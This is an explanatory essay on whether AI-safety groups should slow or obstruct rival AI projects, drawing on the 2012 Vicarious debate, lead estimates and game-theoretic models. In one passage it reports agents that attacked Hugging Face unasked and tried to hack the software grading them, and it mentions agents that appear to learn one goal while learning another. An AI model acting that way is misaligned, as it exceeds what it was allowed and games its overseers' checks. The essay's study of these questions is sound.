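# Whether a Safety-Focused Group Should Try to Slow a Rival AI Project

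## The choice and where it came from

People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, often ask how a safety-focused group should respond to a rival project. A *safety-focused group* is an organisation whose stated purpose includes preventing catastrophe from AI, whether or not it builds AI itself. A *rival project* is another organisation's effort to build advanced AI that the group thinks is not careful enough. The group can leave the rival alone, try to make its work safer, or try to slow it down. People who agree about the danger have disagreed about this choice for well over a decade.

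### A funding round in 2012

On 21 August 2012 a start-up called Vicarious announced that it had raised $15 million. The press release from Good Ventures (2012), the investment firm that led the round, describes software built on "the computational principles of the human brain" and one working system, which interpreted photographs and videos. Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation that was to receive the firm's profits, called it essential "that the right people bring this technology into the world".

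The news frightened a contributor to LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of essays on reasoning and AI by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The contributor's post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work people do. The contributor imagined that the Vicarious money would set off a wave of similar projects worth $450 million over ten years, enough by a rough count for about 1,500 person-years of research. In this scenario, anything that looked like progress would attract more money, and nobody would have a strong incentive to work on safety. The contributor asked whether anyone could reverse the trend in public perception or reduce the number of capable researchers, and whether there were other approaches.

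The request to reduce the number of researchers is already a request to hold back other people's projects. However, one reply insisted that "heading off" should mean hemming in an opponent's stones, as in the board game Go, and not sabotage.

Commenters disagreed, and some wanted outreach. The most prolific of these proposed persuading programmers to refuse work on unsafe AGI, with a confidential hotline for employees unsure whether their project was safe, and perhaps a union that would demand outside inspection. The same commenter wanted public stunts that would make it embarrassing to fund an AGI project without a safety plan, and a survey that could be used to warn companies that 100,000 open-source programmers would build a free competitor if the companies neglected safety. Though presented as outreach, that warning is a threat to race the companies.

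Another commenter argued for finishing the safety theory first. The commenter reasoned that researchers would stop if they knew they were building a dangerous AI, so those who continued would not know, and outsiders could not expect a warning about any particular laboratory either. The commenter concluded that a sensible strategy had to spread awareness of the risk generally and have the theory ready by the time the first AGI went online, rather than target a particular laboratory.

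One participant raised the option of obstruction, asking whether the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded, should spend more of its time on espionage or sabotage. The participant also listed legal but unfriendly measures, such as denying a project's members tenure or hiring away its best people. Most who answered were hostile, mainly because they expected sabotage to drive research into hiding and discredit anyone who warned about AI. One person simply told the original author that there was nothing to worry about.

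### What the Singularity Institute was trying to do

The institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not have human values by default, and the institute moved most of its research to what people now call *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what humans want.

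The group's early strategy is clearest in a short paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They suspected that the obstacle to powerful AI was software. Whoever found the right software might already have more than enough hardware to run many fast copies at once. An AI as good as humans at AI research might then improve itself into a *superintelligence*, a mind far beyond human ability, before researchers and policy-makers had adequate safety measures. Such an AI could kill people without malice, because it might have other uses for the resources they live on. The safety measures therefore had to be ready before anyone built the first such system.

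One way to gain the time was to restrict the technology worldwide, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had suggested in 2000. The paper rejects this in one sentence, arguing that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gives would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The institute chose to promote "Friendly AI", AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it rewrites itself. The paper illustrates the hoped-for stability with Gandhi, who does not want to kill and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. On this view, an AI that starts with the right goals should protect them through every later change. This is a reasonable sketch of a research programme, but the paper never compares the difficulty of enforcing a treaty with that of building Friendly AI, and the choice depends on that comparison.

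The authors still expected a race, and they asked for research into avoiding one that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. A year later, Shulman (2011) described the tension more fully. Humanity might choose to restrict, slow and manage advanced AI to reduce the risk, but a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which pushes states the other way. People also told Yudkowsky that stopping to work on safety would let careless projects win, and he had once talked the same way. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he suggests that they were frightened of being beaten, while a fatal mistake of their own never seemed quite real to them.

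People still dispute whether the institute meant to build the AI itself. Wei Dai, an early critic, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it did, and that the plan was bad even given what people knew then. Dai argues that a small team could not have found all the hidden safety problems in time, so it would either never have dared to launch or have launched recklessly, and that most of the world would not have trusted it with that decision. In the comments, a participant who had spent a decade around the institute's researchers remembers a different plan: technical progress, a public research field, and saner decision-makers. Another reply makes a more useful objection. The plan's defenders had always granted that it was very bad and claimed only that the others were worse, so a list of its faults cannot refute it. The plan has to be compared with an alternative, and so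 does a proposal to slow a rival.

MIRI has since reversed itself and now calls for stopping AI development altogether until somebody solves alignment, which it does not expect to happen in time otherwise. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on the institute's research to propose a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He admits that compliance would be hard to verify. The 2010 objection to a treaty therefore remains, but the institute's opinion of the alternative has changed.

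### What the group can do

Arranged by how much force they put on the rival, from none upwards, the options are these.

1. Let the rival proceed, and spend the effort on something else.
2. Help it be safer, by giving it research, tests or tools that it can use. Completing the safety theory before anyone needs it belongs here, provided the rival would adopt it.
3. Compete with it, so that a more careful project arrives first. Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* ranks a win by "the good guys" second best, for the case where something better is out of reach. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a companion page to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the option outright: nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so it does not matter who builds one.
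4. Persuade it, through its staff, its managers or its investors. Peter Thiel's venture firm had put money into Vicarious while Thiel supported the Singularity Institute, and when readers of a second LessWrong thread, *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, wondered how he squared the two, one guess was that a share in the company bought him influence over its direction.
5. Pause its own work and ask the rival to match.
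6. Use law or supply against it: legislation, a treaty, or control over the chips, money and people that it needs. The prolific commenter of 2012 even considered patenting every conceivable method of making AGI and refusing permission to use them, then listed the flaws. Patents expire, they publish the idea, and they restrain only people who obey the law.
7. Sabotage it.

To *obstruct* a rival project is to slow it without its consent. This includes law, supply and sabotage, but not persuasion or a matched pause, because the rival agrees to those, even when they slow it just as much. The ranking does not measure danger to the world. Competing puts hardly any direct force on the rival, but it may well do more to bring dangerous AI closer than some of the options ranked below it.

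The first of two distinctions that apply across the list is between not speeding AI up and slowing someone else down. A group can decline to publish a method, fund a start-up or train a larger model without anyone's permission and without judging any particular competitor. Slowing someone else down requires a judgement about that project and some means of affecting it. A group can consistently limit its own work while refusing to slow anyone else's. In her 2022 AI Impacts essay, *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace asks whether slowing others down is a good idea at all.

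The other distinction is between a group that builds AI and one that does not. A builder can compete with the rival or offer a pause that the rival has reason to match, but it can also profit from the rival's trouble. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports critics' worry that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up. A builder may also profit from slowing its own work. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market commentary, puts Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, of which only 27 per cent served customers whose use brought in revenue. Much of the rest went on training, research and free users, so slower development could improve the company's margins.

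When an AI developer tries to slow a rival, an outsider cannot tell from the act alone whether the motive is fear or money, so the act does not prove bad faith. A group without a product cannot gain commercially from the delay, but it may still want donations, influence or vindication. It also has no work of its own to pause in exchange.

### Leads, delays and the two arguments

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. A *lead* is how far ahead one project is of the next, usually given in months. A *delay* is how much later a dangerous capability first arrives, at any project, because of some action. The time a rival loses can be longer than the resulting delay. If the front-runner has a three-month lead and loses a year, the delay is only three months, provided the runner-up carries on as before. If the rival was not in front, there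 may be no delay at all.

*Racing* means developing as fast as possible, with fewer precautions, for fear that a competitor will get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of this, in which several teams each have an incentive to build the first AI because it will be so powerful. *Pacing* means letting capabilities grow, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that existing safety methods and institutions can handle, and it rises as they improve.

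*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about two firms, puts these terms into simple arithmetic. Suppose the firms are level with each other at a distance D from the safety threshold, where D is negative below the threshold. If racing advances capability at speed 1 and safety advances at a slower speed g, firms below the threshold can race without risk for −D/(1 − g) units of time before they have to start pacing. With g at a quarter and the firms three units below, that is four units of time. Firms that have overshot must wait for safety to catch up, which takes D/g if capability stands still. Slow safety progress makes this wait long. With g at a quarter, even one unit of overshoot requires four units of waiting.

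The argument for slowing the rival is that delay gives people time to develop better safety frameworks, meaning methods for aligning an AI, tests that reveal when one is dangerous, and laws and institutions that can act on the results. If the rival is about to cross the threshold, each month of delay allows time to raise it, and a group that otherwise expects a catastrophe has good reason to sacrifice a lot for that time. This works only if safety work advances during the delay. Yudkowsky and colleagues held that learning how to reduce the risks becomes easier as advanced AI gets closer, in which case a late month would be worth more than a month in 2012. A delay can also create an *overhang*, computing power or methods that accumulate during the delay and allow a sudden jump when it ends. The glut of hardware that Yudkowsky and colleagues worried about is an early version of this idea.

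The case against slowing the rival is that its project may not lead to general intelligence, and that opposing it could draw the group into the race. Readers of the second 2012 thread looked at Vicarious's planned applications and suspected that the company was building a decent vision system and not even aiming at general intelligence. Slowing a project like that would gain no time, and the group would waste effort and lose goodwill. To show that the rival must be stopped, the group also has to tell everyone how close general intelligence is and how much there is to gain from it. If it decides that people will listen only to frontier developers, it needs a competitive model of its own. Wei Dai believes that the plan to build Friendly AI predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention. A commenter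 in the same discussion doubts that the plan had this effect and puts more of the blame on loud public talk about the stakes. That would still be a problem for the group, because campaigning against a rival requires a good deal of such talk.

Frontier AI companies are now openly discussing how to slow themselves and one another. On 24 November 2026, Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible key to coordinating a slowdown. Six days later, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks and asked for a federal law binding every company. A few hours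 later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans.

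## Judging whether the rival is close enough to matter

Slowing a rival is pointless if it was never going to build anything dangerous, or would have built it long after someone else did. Several people raised this objection to the alarm over Vicarious in 2012, and one of them gave numerical estimates.

### The arithmetic of 2012

*Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* assumed that a third of the $450 million would go to basic research on AGI capabilities and pay for 1,500 person-years, which works out to $100,000 per person-year. A commenter replied that AI-related fields already had about 10,000 researchers. They would put in at least 100,000 person-years over the same ten years, so the imagined wave of projects would add about 1.5 per cent. On the same assumptions, Vicarious's own $15 million would pay for about 50 person-years, roughly the amount of work the whole field did every two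 days.

Someone else objected that these person-years were not interchangeable, because most AI research at the time went into narrow tools, and a year spent on general AI seemed much more likely to produce something dangerous. If each such year counts ten times as much, the wave adds 15 per cent instead of 1.5. To match the rest of the field, each would have to count about 67 times as much. The first commenter had conceded that private projects might be more threatening than academic ones, but found a hundredfold difference implausible.

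Nobody in the thread could estimate the multiplier, because it depended on where general intelligence would come from. The objector's example of relevant theory was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every program the universe might be running. Another participant suspected that AIXI was a thought experiment with little practical use, and that machine learning researchers were already finding general ways to learn. That guess has held up much better, since today's frontier models came from machine learning, which the objector had mostly set aside as narrow.

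The sum has a different weakness. It measures a share of effort, but the group needs the probability that a particular project gets there first. An unusual project with a tiny share of the staff might have a substantial chance of doing so. However, an outsider would have to recognise that project in advance, and one commenter found it hard to imagine how anybody could distinguish it from the thousands of ambitious AGI projects that fail.

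### What became of Vicarious

Vicarious attracted the kind of money that the contributor had feared. It said it had over $250 million in backing from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, more than half of what the contributor had imagined for the entire wave. The company published research in *Science*, worked on automation for customers such as Pitney Bowes, and ended up as a robotics business.

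In April 2022, Vicarious was bought by Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* reported that the chief executive, Scott Phoenix, would join Intrinsic with a team of engineers, while the chief technology officer, Dileep George, would join DeepMind with a smaller team. Intrinsic has since joined Google, according to The American Bazaar.

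Anthropic co-founder Clark (2022) describes Vicarious in the newsletter *Import AI 293* as a laboratory that spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. If that is right, the readers who doubted in 2012 that the company was aiming at general intelligence were mistaken. But they were right that it posed no near-term danger, so a campaign to obstruct it would only have delayed some robotics work.

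Vicarious's failure is only weak evidence that a group can safely ignore small start-ups. DeepMind was also a small start-up in 2012, and a group using the same arithmetic would have dismissed it too. Google bought DeepMind two years later, and DeepMind now builds Google's frontier models.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

The best-known misjudgement of a rival's progress comes from the Second World War. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he saw that it could lead to bombs. After German chemists split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, he had every reason to think Germany was ahead. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. The resulting Manhattan Project consumed 0.4 per cent of American economic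 output in its peak year.

Germany decided in June 1942 not to pursue a bomb programme on the Allies' scale. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms production needed the materials and workers. The Allies first achieved a chain reaction in Chicago that December, and they had no competitor for most of their project.

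They obtained good evidence of this only in November 1944. An intelligence unit called Alsos was following the Allied armies across Europe in search of German nuclear scientists and their papers. In Strasbourg it found the files of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, heard towards the end of that year that the Germans had given up. He had joined to deter Hitler, so he asked to leave, and he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason. Rotblat later recalled that anyone at Los Alamos could have worked out more simply, from how long the Americans were taking, that the Germans were not going to be first.

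It is hard to blame the scientists for starting work on the atomic bomb. A Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been catastrophic, and in 1939 it was reasonable to fear one. But finding out how close Germany was to a bomb made little difference to the project, which is harder to defend. Work continued, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl compare this to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 they could find only four, while the United States had about forty. The Army and the Navy had doubted the gap, but officials sidelined their dissent and kept the true numbers secret for years. The American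 build-up also hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. Belfield and Ruhl call this "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that is poorly suited to a state's actual situation.

These cases show that a sincere and brilliant group can be wrong about a rival for years, and that secrecy makes the error last longer. They can't be used to estimate how often fears about a rival are wrong, because Belfield and Ruhl were looking for fears that turned out to be overblown. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, it tested one in August 1949.

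### What an outsider can measure

Outsiders can learn much more about AI companies than they could about wartime Germany, because the companies sell their models and anyone can test them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point gap between two models represents a little under a month of progress.

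The table below applies that rate to a leading model from each of five developers, using Epoch AI's scores from May 2026. Newer models have replaced these, but the gaps between the scores are informative.

| Developer | Model and release | Score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 156.6 | 2.3 |
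| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The order of the American companies is not reliable. Epoch's uncertainty range is about 156 to 167 for the OpenAI model and about 153 to 164 for the Anthropic model, so the two could easily be level or reversed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei, an insider, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a few months at most usually separate the American frontier companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He had a reason to make the gaps sound small, because he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was "very substantial", but the scores suggest that he did not understate them by much.

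Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every frontier model in that period was American. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at about six and a half months. By contrast, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the gap in model performance effectively closed, and adds that Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards. These findings may differ partly because rankings based on which answers users prefer can show a near-tie between models that differ substantially on hard technical problems. Performance on those problems is the better guide for a group worried about catastrophe.

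Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of the year. It also put the average gap in scores at 8 points, which would be nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Both figures can be right because the best models' scores rise in jumps rather than steadily. Kimi K2.6, for instance, was 6.6 months behind judging by its score, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score only five months before Kimi's release. A lag in months is therefore only a rough estimate, and an error of two months is large when the entire lead may be three.

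The gap also depends on the capability. In October 2026 Epoch AI compared models on cyber tasks alone and found the best open model six to seven months behind, according to its *Open-weight models* page. A group that fears AI-run cyberattacks should use that figure. A group that fears AI automating AI research would want a measure of that ability, and an overall score is a poor substitute.

### What public releases leave out

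All of these comparisons date a model from its public release, but companies finish models earlier and test and use them internally, sometimes for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this makes the American lead look smaller than it is, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The author therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The extra two months are a personal estimate, but the reasoning seems sound.

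Between two American companies, the bias could go either way, because each may have something better in-house and an outsider who sees only the products cannot tell whose internal work is further along. The public record may also be becoming less reliable. Freedom Bunker reported that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Its products could then stay the same for months while its internal models improved. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. This kind of concealment also changes how competitors behave, since they cannot see each other's position either.

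A small gap can also mislead if the rival stays close only by following the leader. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, a technique called *distillation*, and buy training data months after American companies do, at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk reports that IFP, a think tank, estimated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, but if it is roughly right, a developer seven months behind would need to do much more than maintain its present speed to arrive first.

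People can also fear a rival more than the measurements justify. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and got no clear answer. Qian argues that people keep finding reasons to think China is about to win in things that do not decide who leads. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI. A few prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This looks worryingly like the missile gap, when people judged the rival by its ambitions and raw resources instead of a count of its weapons. Qian is arguing for a position, and a gap of seven months is much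 less reassuring than four missiles against forty. Still, if the group is really using the evidence, it should be able to name the lead at which it would stop worrying.

### A frontier company and a new entrant

In 2012, nobody knew whether Vicarious's approach would work. There is little such doubt about a frontier company now. Its models improve on a measurable trend, it has the computing power to continue, and its managers say openly that they are automating their own research. It could still hit an obstacle, but planning on one would be risky. The remaining doubt is which company will first build a given dangerous system. Several are so close together that nobody can say, so even a company that is certain to build the system may not determine when it first arrives.

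There is still strong reason to doubt that a new entrant could catch up, and the Chinese record adds to it. According to 80,000 Hours, over half of the world's leading AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and the country's developers include companies as large as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet none of those developers has led the field since 2023. A start-up with a few hundred million dollars and no unusual access to chips is in a much weaker position than they are.

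Vicarious had to invent its own system, but an entrant today can download an open model and start a few months behind the best in the world. Because getting close is now easy, closeness alone is weak evidence of danger. Overtaking the frontier still takes enormous computing power or a method that nobody else has. Either would be a reason to look again at an entrant, and the computing power is fairly hard to hide. People hoped or feared that Vicarious had such a method, but ten years passed without any sign of it.

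### The odds at which obstruction pays

Suppose, for illustration, that obstructing a rival always adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because the group loses goodwill and research is driven into secrecy. Suppose it also removes 5 points if the rival would otherwise have been first, and nothing if it would not. If *p* is the probability that the rival would have been first, the net reduction in risk is 5*p* − 0.5 points, so obstruction lowers the risk only if *p* is above 10 per cent.

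If the 1.5 per cent from 2012 is a rough estimate of *p* for a typical start-up, obstructing one raises the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. For one of four equally placed frontier companies, *p* is 25 per cent and obstruction lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. On these numbers, only the frontier company is worth obstructing.

But the result for the frontier company depends heavily on the saving being 5 points. Competitors are only a few months behind, so the delay is short, and the next company may be no more careful. If the saving is only 1 point, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent, and no company in an evenly matched group of four meets that threshold. The case for obstruction is strongest against a careless rival with a long lead, and the figures above show no American company with such a lead.

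In the example, obstructing a rival that would never have been first does 0.5 points of harm. Leaving alone a rival that would have been first forgoes a net benefit of 4.5 points, which is the 5 points saved by obstructing it minus the 0.5 points of harm. A missed threat is therefore nine times as bad as a false alarm, which is why a probability as low as 10 per cent can justify acting. Most people who favour intervening early rely on some version of this asymmetry, and it is a serious argument.

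The smaller number may understate the harm of a false alarm. The false alarm of 1939 about a German bomb produced nuclear weapons years before anyone would otherwise have paid for them. If a false alarm about a rival led a safety-focused group to build dangerous AI sooner, that might add 4.5 points of risk as well, and the break-even probability would then be 50 per cent. The harm from false alarms also accumulates. A group that obstructed twenty start-ups, each with a 2 per cent chance of being first, would on average add 0.4 points of risk each time, and fewer people would probably listen to its twenty-first warning.

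The group can investigate the rival before deciding whether to obstruct it. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be a serious contender, with a 30 per cent chance of being first, or a hopeless one, with a 2 per cent chance. The average is 16 per cent, so obstructing at once lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points. Finding out first and obstructing only a serious contender would lower it by an expected 0.5 points. On these numbers, the inquiry adds two-thirds to the value of the policy, before subtracting any harm from the delay. It adds nothing unless the group would drop its plan on learning that the rival was hopeless. Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

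## Working out what a delay would buy

The last example assumed that obstructing a front-running rival would reduce risk by 5 points. In practice, that reduction would have to come from the delay, unless the next project were more careful. The argument for delay is that safety work keeps raising the safety threshold, so a dangerous capability that arrives later is less likely to exceed it.

People might waste the time a delay gives them, or be unable to learn much until the models are stronger. The delay could also end in a sudden jump in capabilities that catches everyone unprepared. Meanwhile, people go without whatever good the AI would have done. And a group can slow a rival without delaying dangerous AI at all.

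### Grace's case for slowing AI

In a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had barely considered slowing it down. In her caricature, they spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, give up, and then reject stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace did not claim to know that slowing AI would work, though her first guess was "probably". She complained that people demanded much more evidence that slowing AI was feasible than they did for alignment research.

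She used "slowing" broadly: it could mean less AI research overall, a shift from riskier work to safer work, or a halt to one kind of system until people were confident it was safe. None of these targets a particular company, so her argument only partly supports obstructing a rival.

Grace listed technologies that people had held back, in reply to the many who dismissed slowing AI because they thought valuable technologies were inevitable. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Progress can also be slow when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples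 suggest that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. They are weaker evidence about technologies with military uses, since, as one of her readers pointed out, nuclear power stalled while very little stood in the way of nuclear weapons.

Other people accepted that restraint was possible but thought AI was an arms race, in which whoever held back would lose. Grace tested this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, so each player should build whatever the other does. Grace then adds a probability *p* that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, which costs each player 10 units. When *p* is 50 per cent, each player should copy the other.

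Her payoffs also show where the advice changes. A player who builds alone gains 9 units if the world survives and loses 11 if it doesn't, an average of 9 − 20*p*, so building is worthwhile only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player is building, the danger exists either way. Building then lowers the player's payoff by 1 unit but avoids a loss of 10 if the world survives, so it is worthwhile as long as *p* is below 90 per cent.

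Grace says she made the numbers up, and extinction is worse than losing ten times a research budget. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, the 45 per cent falls to about 8 per cent, but the 90 per cent does not change, because the rival has already put the world at risk. In this game, a greater fear of extinction makes mutual restraint more attractive but gives no extra reason to hold back alone. The game makes racing look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes that a second builder adds no danger.

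Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one version, unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, but half of the group's safety work carries over to it. In this version, the group should work only on safety, even though its chance of reaching AGI first would fall from 50 per cent to zero, because bringing the rival halfway to full safety outweighs the lost chance of winning. This is a good argument for helping a rival but a weak one for obstructing it. It also depends on the rival using the research, which a secretive or contemptuous company might not do.

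Grace had shorter answers to some other dismissals:

- People said that campaigning for slower AI would betray friendly AI researchers. She replied that most researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that the median respondent in a survey of the field put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. The companies might retaliate, but she thought that was a practical risk and no reason to call caution a betrayal.
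- People said that regulators were too ignorant to regulate AI well. She replied that ignorant regulation slows things down all the time. This is plausible for an entire field, but a group that wants to slow one rival has to know which rival matters.
- People said that convincing the world was hopeless. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, and admitted that she had little evidence. The limits that leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November 2026 are some support for her guess, though Anthropic's six-week postponement is a small slowdown.

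A later reviewer judged the essay very influential and most of its arguments good. Around the time it appeared, the reviewer and many others started to treat slowing AI as a goal. But the reviewer disliked much of what followed, because the arguments that caught on were often about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation. Anyone who accepted those arguments would have to oppose a large share of all new technology, and the reviewer thought technological progress had driven humanity's success and that there should be a strong presumption against stopping it. Allies who want a delay because of copyright also have no particular reason to use the extra time to work on alignment.

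### Whether anyone would use the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to fix their alignment problems, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote this in September 2026, two months before he postponed his company's training run.

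This view is convenient for Amodei. A pause in 2023 would have held back his company while it was still establishing itself, whereas a pause now that bound every company would, as he says himself, let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. But he has a good example of what researchers can learn from stronger models. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack into the software that was grading them. Researchers could not have learned how hundreds of capable agents misbehave together by experimenting on a 2023 model.

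He is probably too dismissive of the earlier pause. In a 2022 post about "buying time", Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez pointed to work showing that agents can seem to learn one goal while actually learning another. That work didn't use a frontier model, and setting up an inspectorate or training new researchers doesn't require one either.

Larsen and colleagues argue that a year's delay would help more just before AI becomes dangerous than it would early on. An early delay gives everyone in the field an extra year, so by the time AI is dangerous, more researchers will have joined and they will understand the problem better. It also leaves more time for research in which each result depends on the one before. A late delay has the same advantages, and it comes when researchers can see how the dangerous system will be built. They can also use AI assistants by then, which might make a year of alignment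 research worth five to ten times as much.

If the lower figure is right, about ten weeks at the end are worth a year at the beginning. A pause in 2023 would then have helped, but much less than the same pause now. It would also have delayed today's models without lengthening the period between them and something worse, which is the period Amodei wants to extend. The multiplier was only a guess, though, and Larsen and colleagues noted that it depends on the assistants helping alignment more than they help capabilities. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. If so, each late month contains both more safety research and more progress towards danger.

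*Slowing AI*, a series of posts from a project supported by AI Impacts, treats "slowing AI" as a poor name for the real goal, which includes lengthening "crunch time", the last stretch before AI becomes dangerous, and slowing the risky work in particular. A reader of the post by Larsen and colleagues thought that they had blurred this distinction by talking simply about longer timelines. Careful companies that slow down now may use up the lead that would have let them slow down at the end. A company with a three-month lead can wait three months only once, and should probably do so when waiting would help most. This is no reason to postpone a law that slows every competitor equally, because such a law does not use up anyone's lead.

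The 2022 post was mainly about careers. Larsen and colleagues thought that about a fifth of alignment researchers were working on buying time and that about half should be. The work they had in mind was mostly persuasion, and included tests for dangerous behaviour, clearer papers and conversations with AI companies. Their main reason was that a delay helps every researcher at once, including the best, who might be 50 to 100 times as productive as the median.

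On a first estimate, delay looks very favourable. Suppose there are 300 alignment researchers, which was a reader's guess at the time, and dangerous AI is ten years away. Someone who works on alignment throughout contributes ten researcher-years. Delaying dangerous AI by 12 days gives each of the 300 researchers 12 more days, which is also about ten researcher-years in total.

But the same reader guessed that 30,000 people were working to advance capabilities. If someone spends ten years cancelling out the work of one average member of that group, the delay is a 30,000th of ten years, or about three hours. Three hours for each of 300 researchers adds up to a tenth of a researcher-year, a hundredth of what the person would have contributed by doing alignment work directly. Buying time is the better career only for someone who can slow capabilities a hundred times as effectively. A person who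 writes a test that makes several companies stop might manage that, but most people wouldn't. Larsen and colleagues were more optimistic. They estimated that each hour a researcher spent buying time would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, though they were already revising the estimate when they published it.

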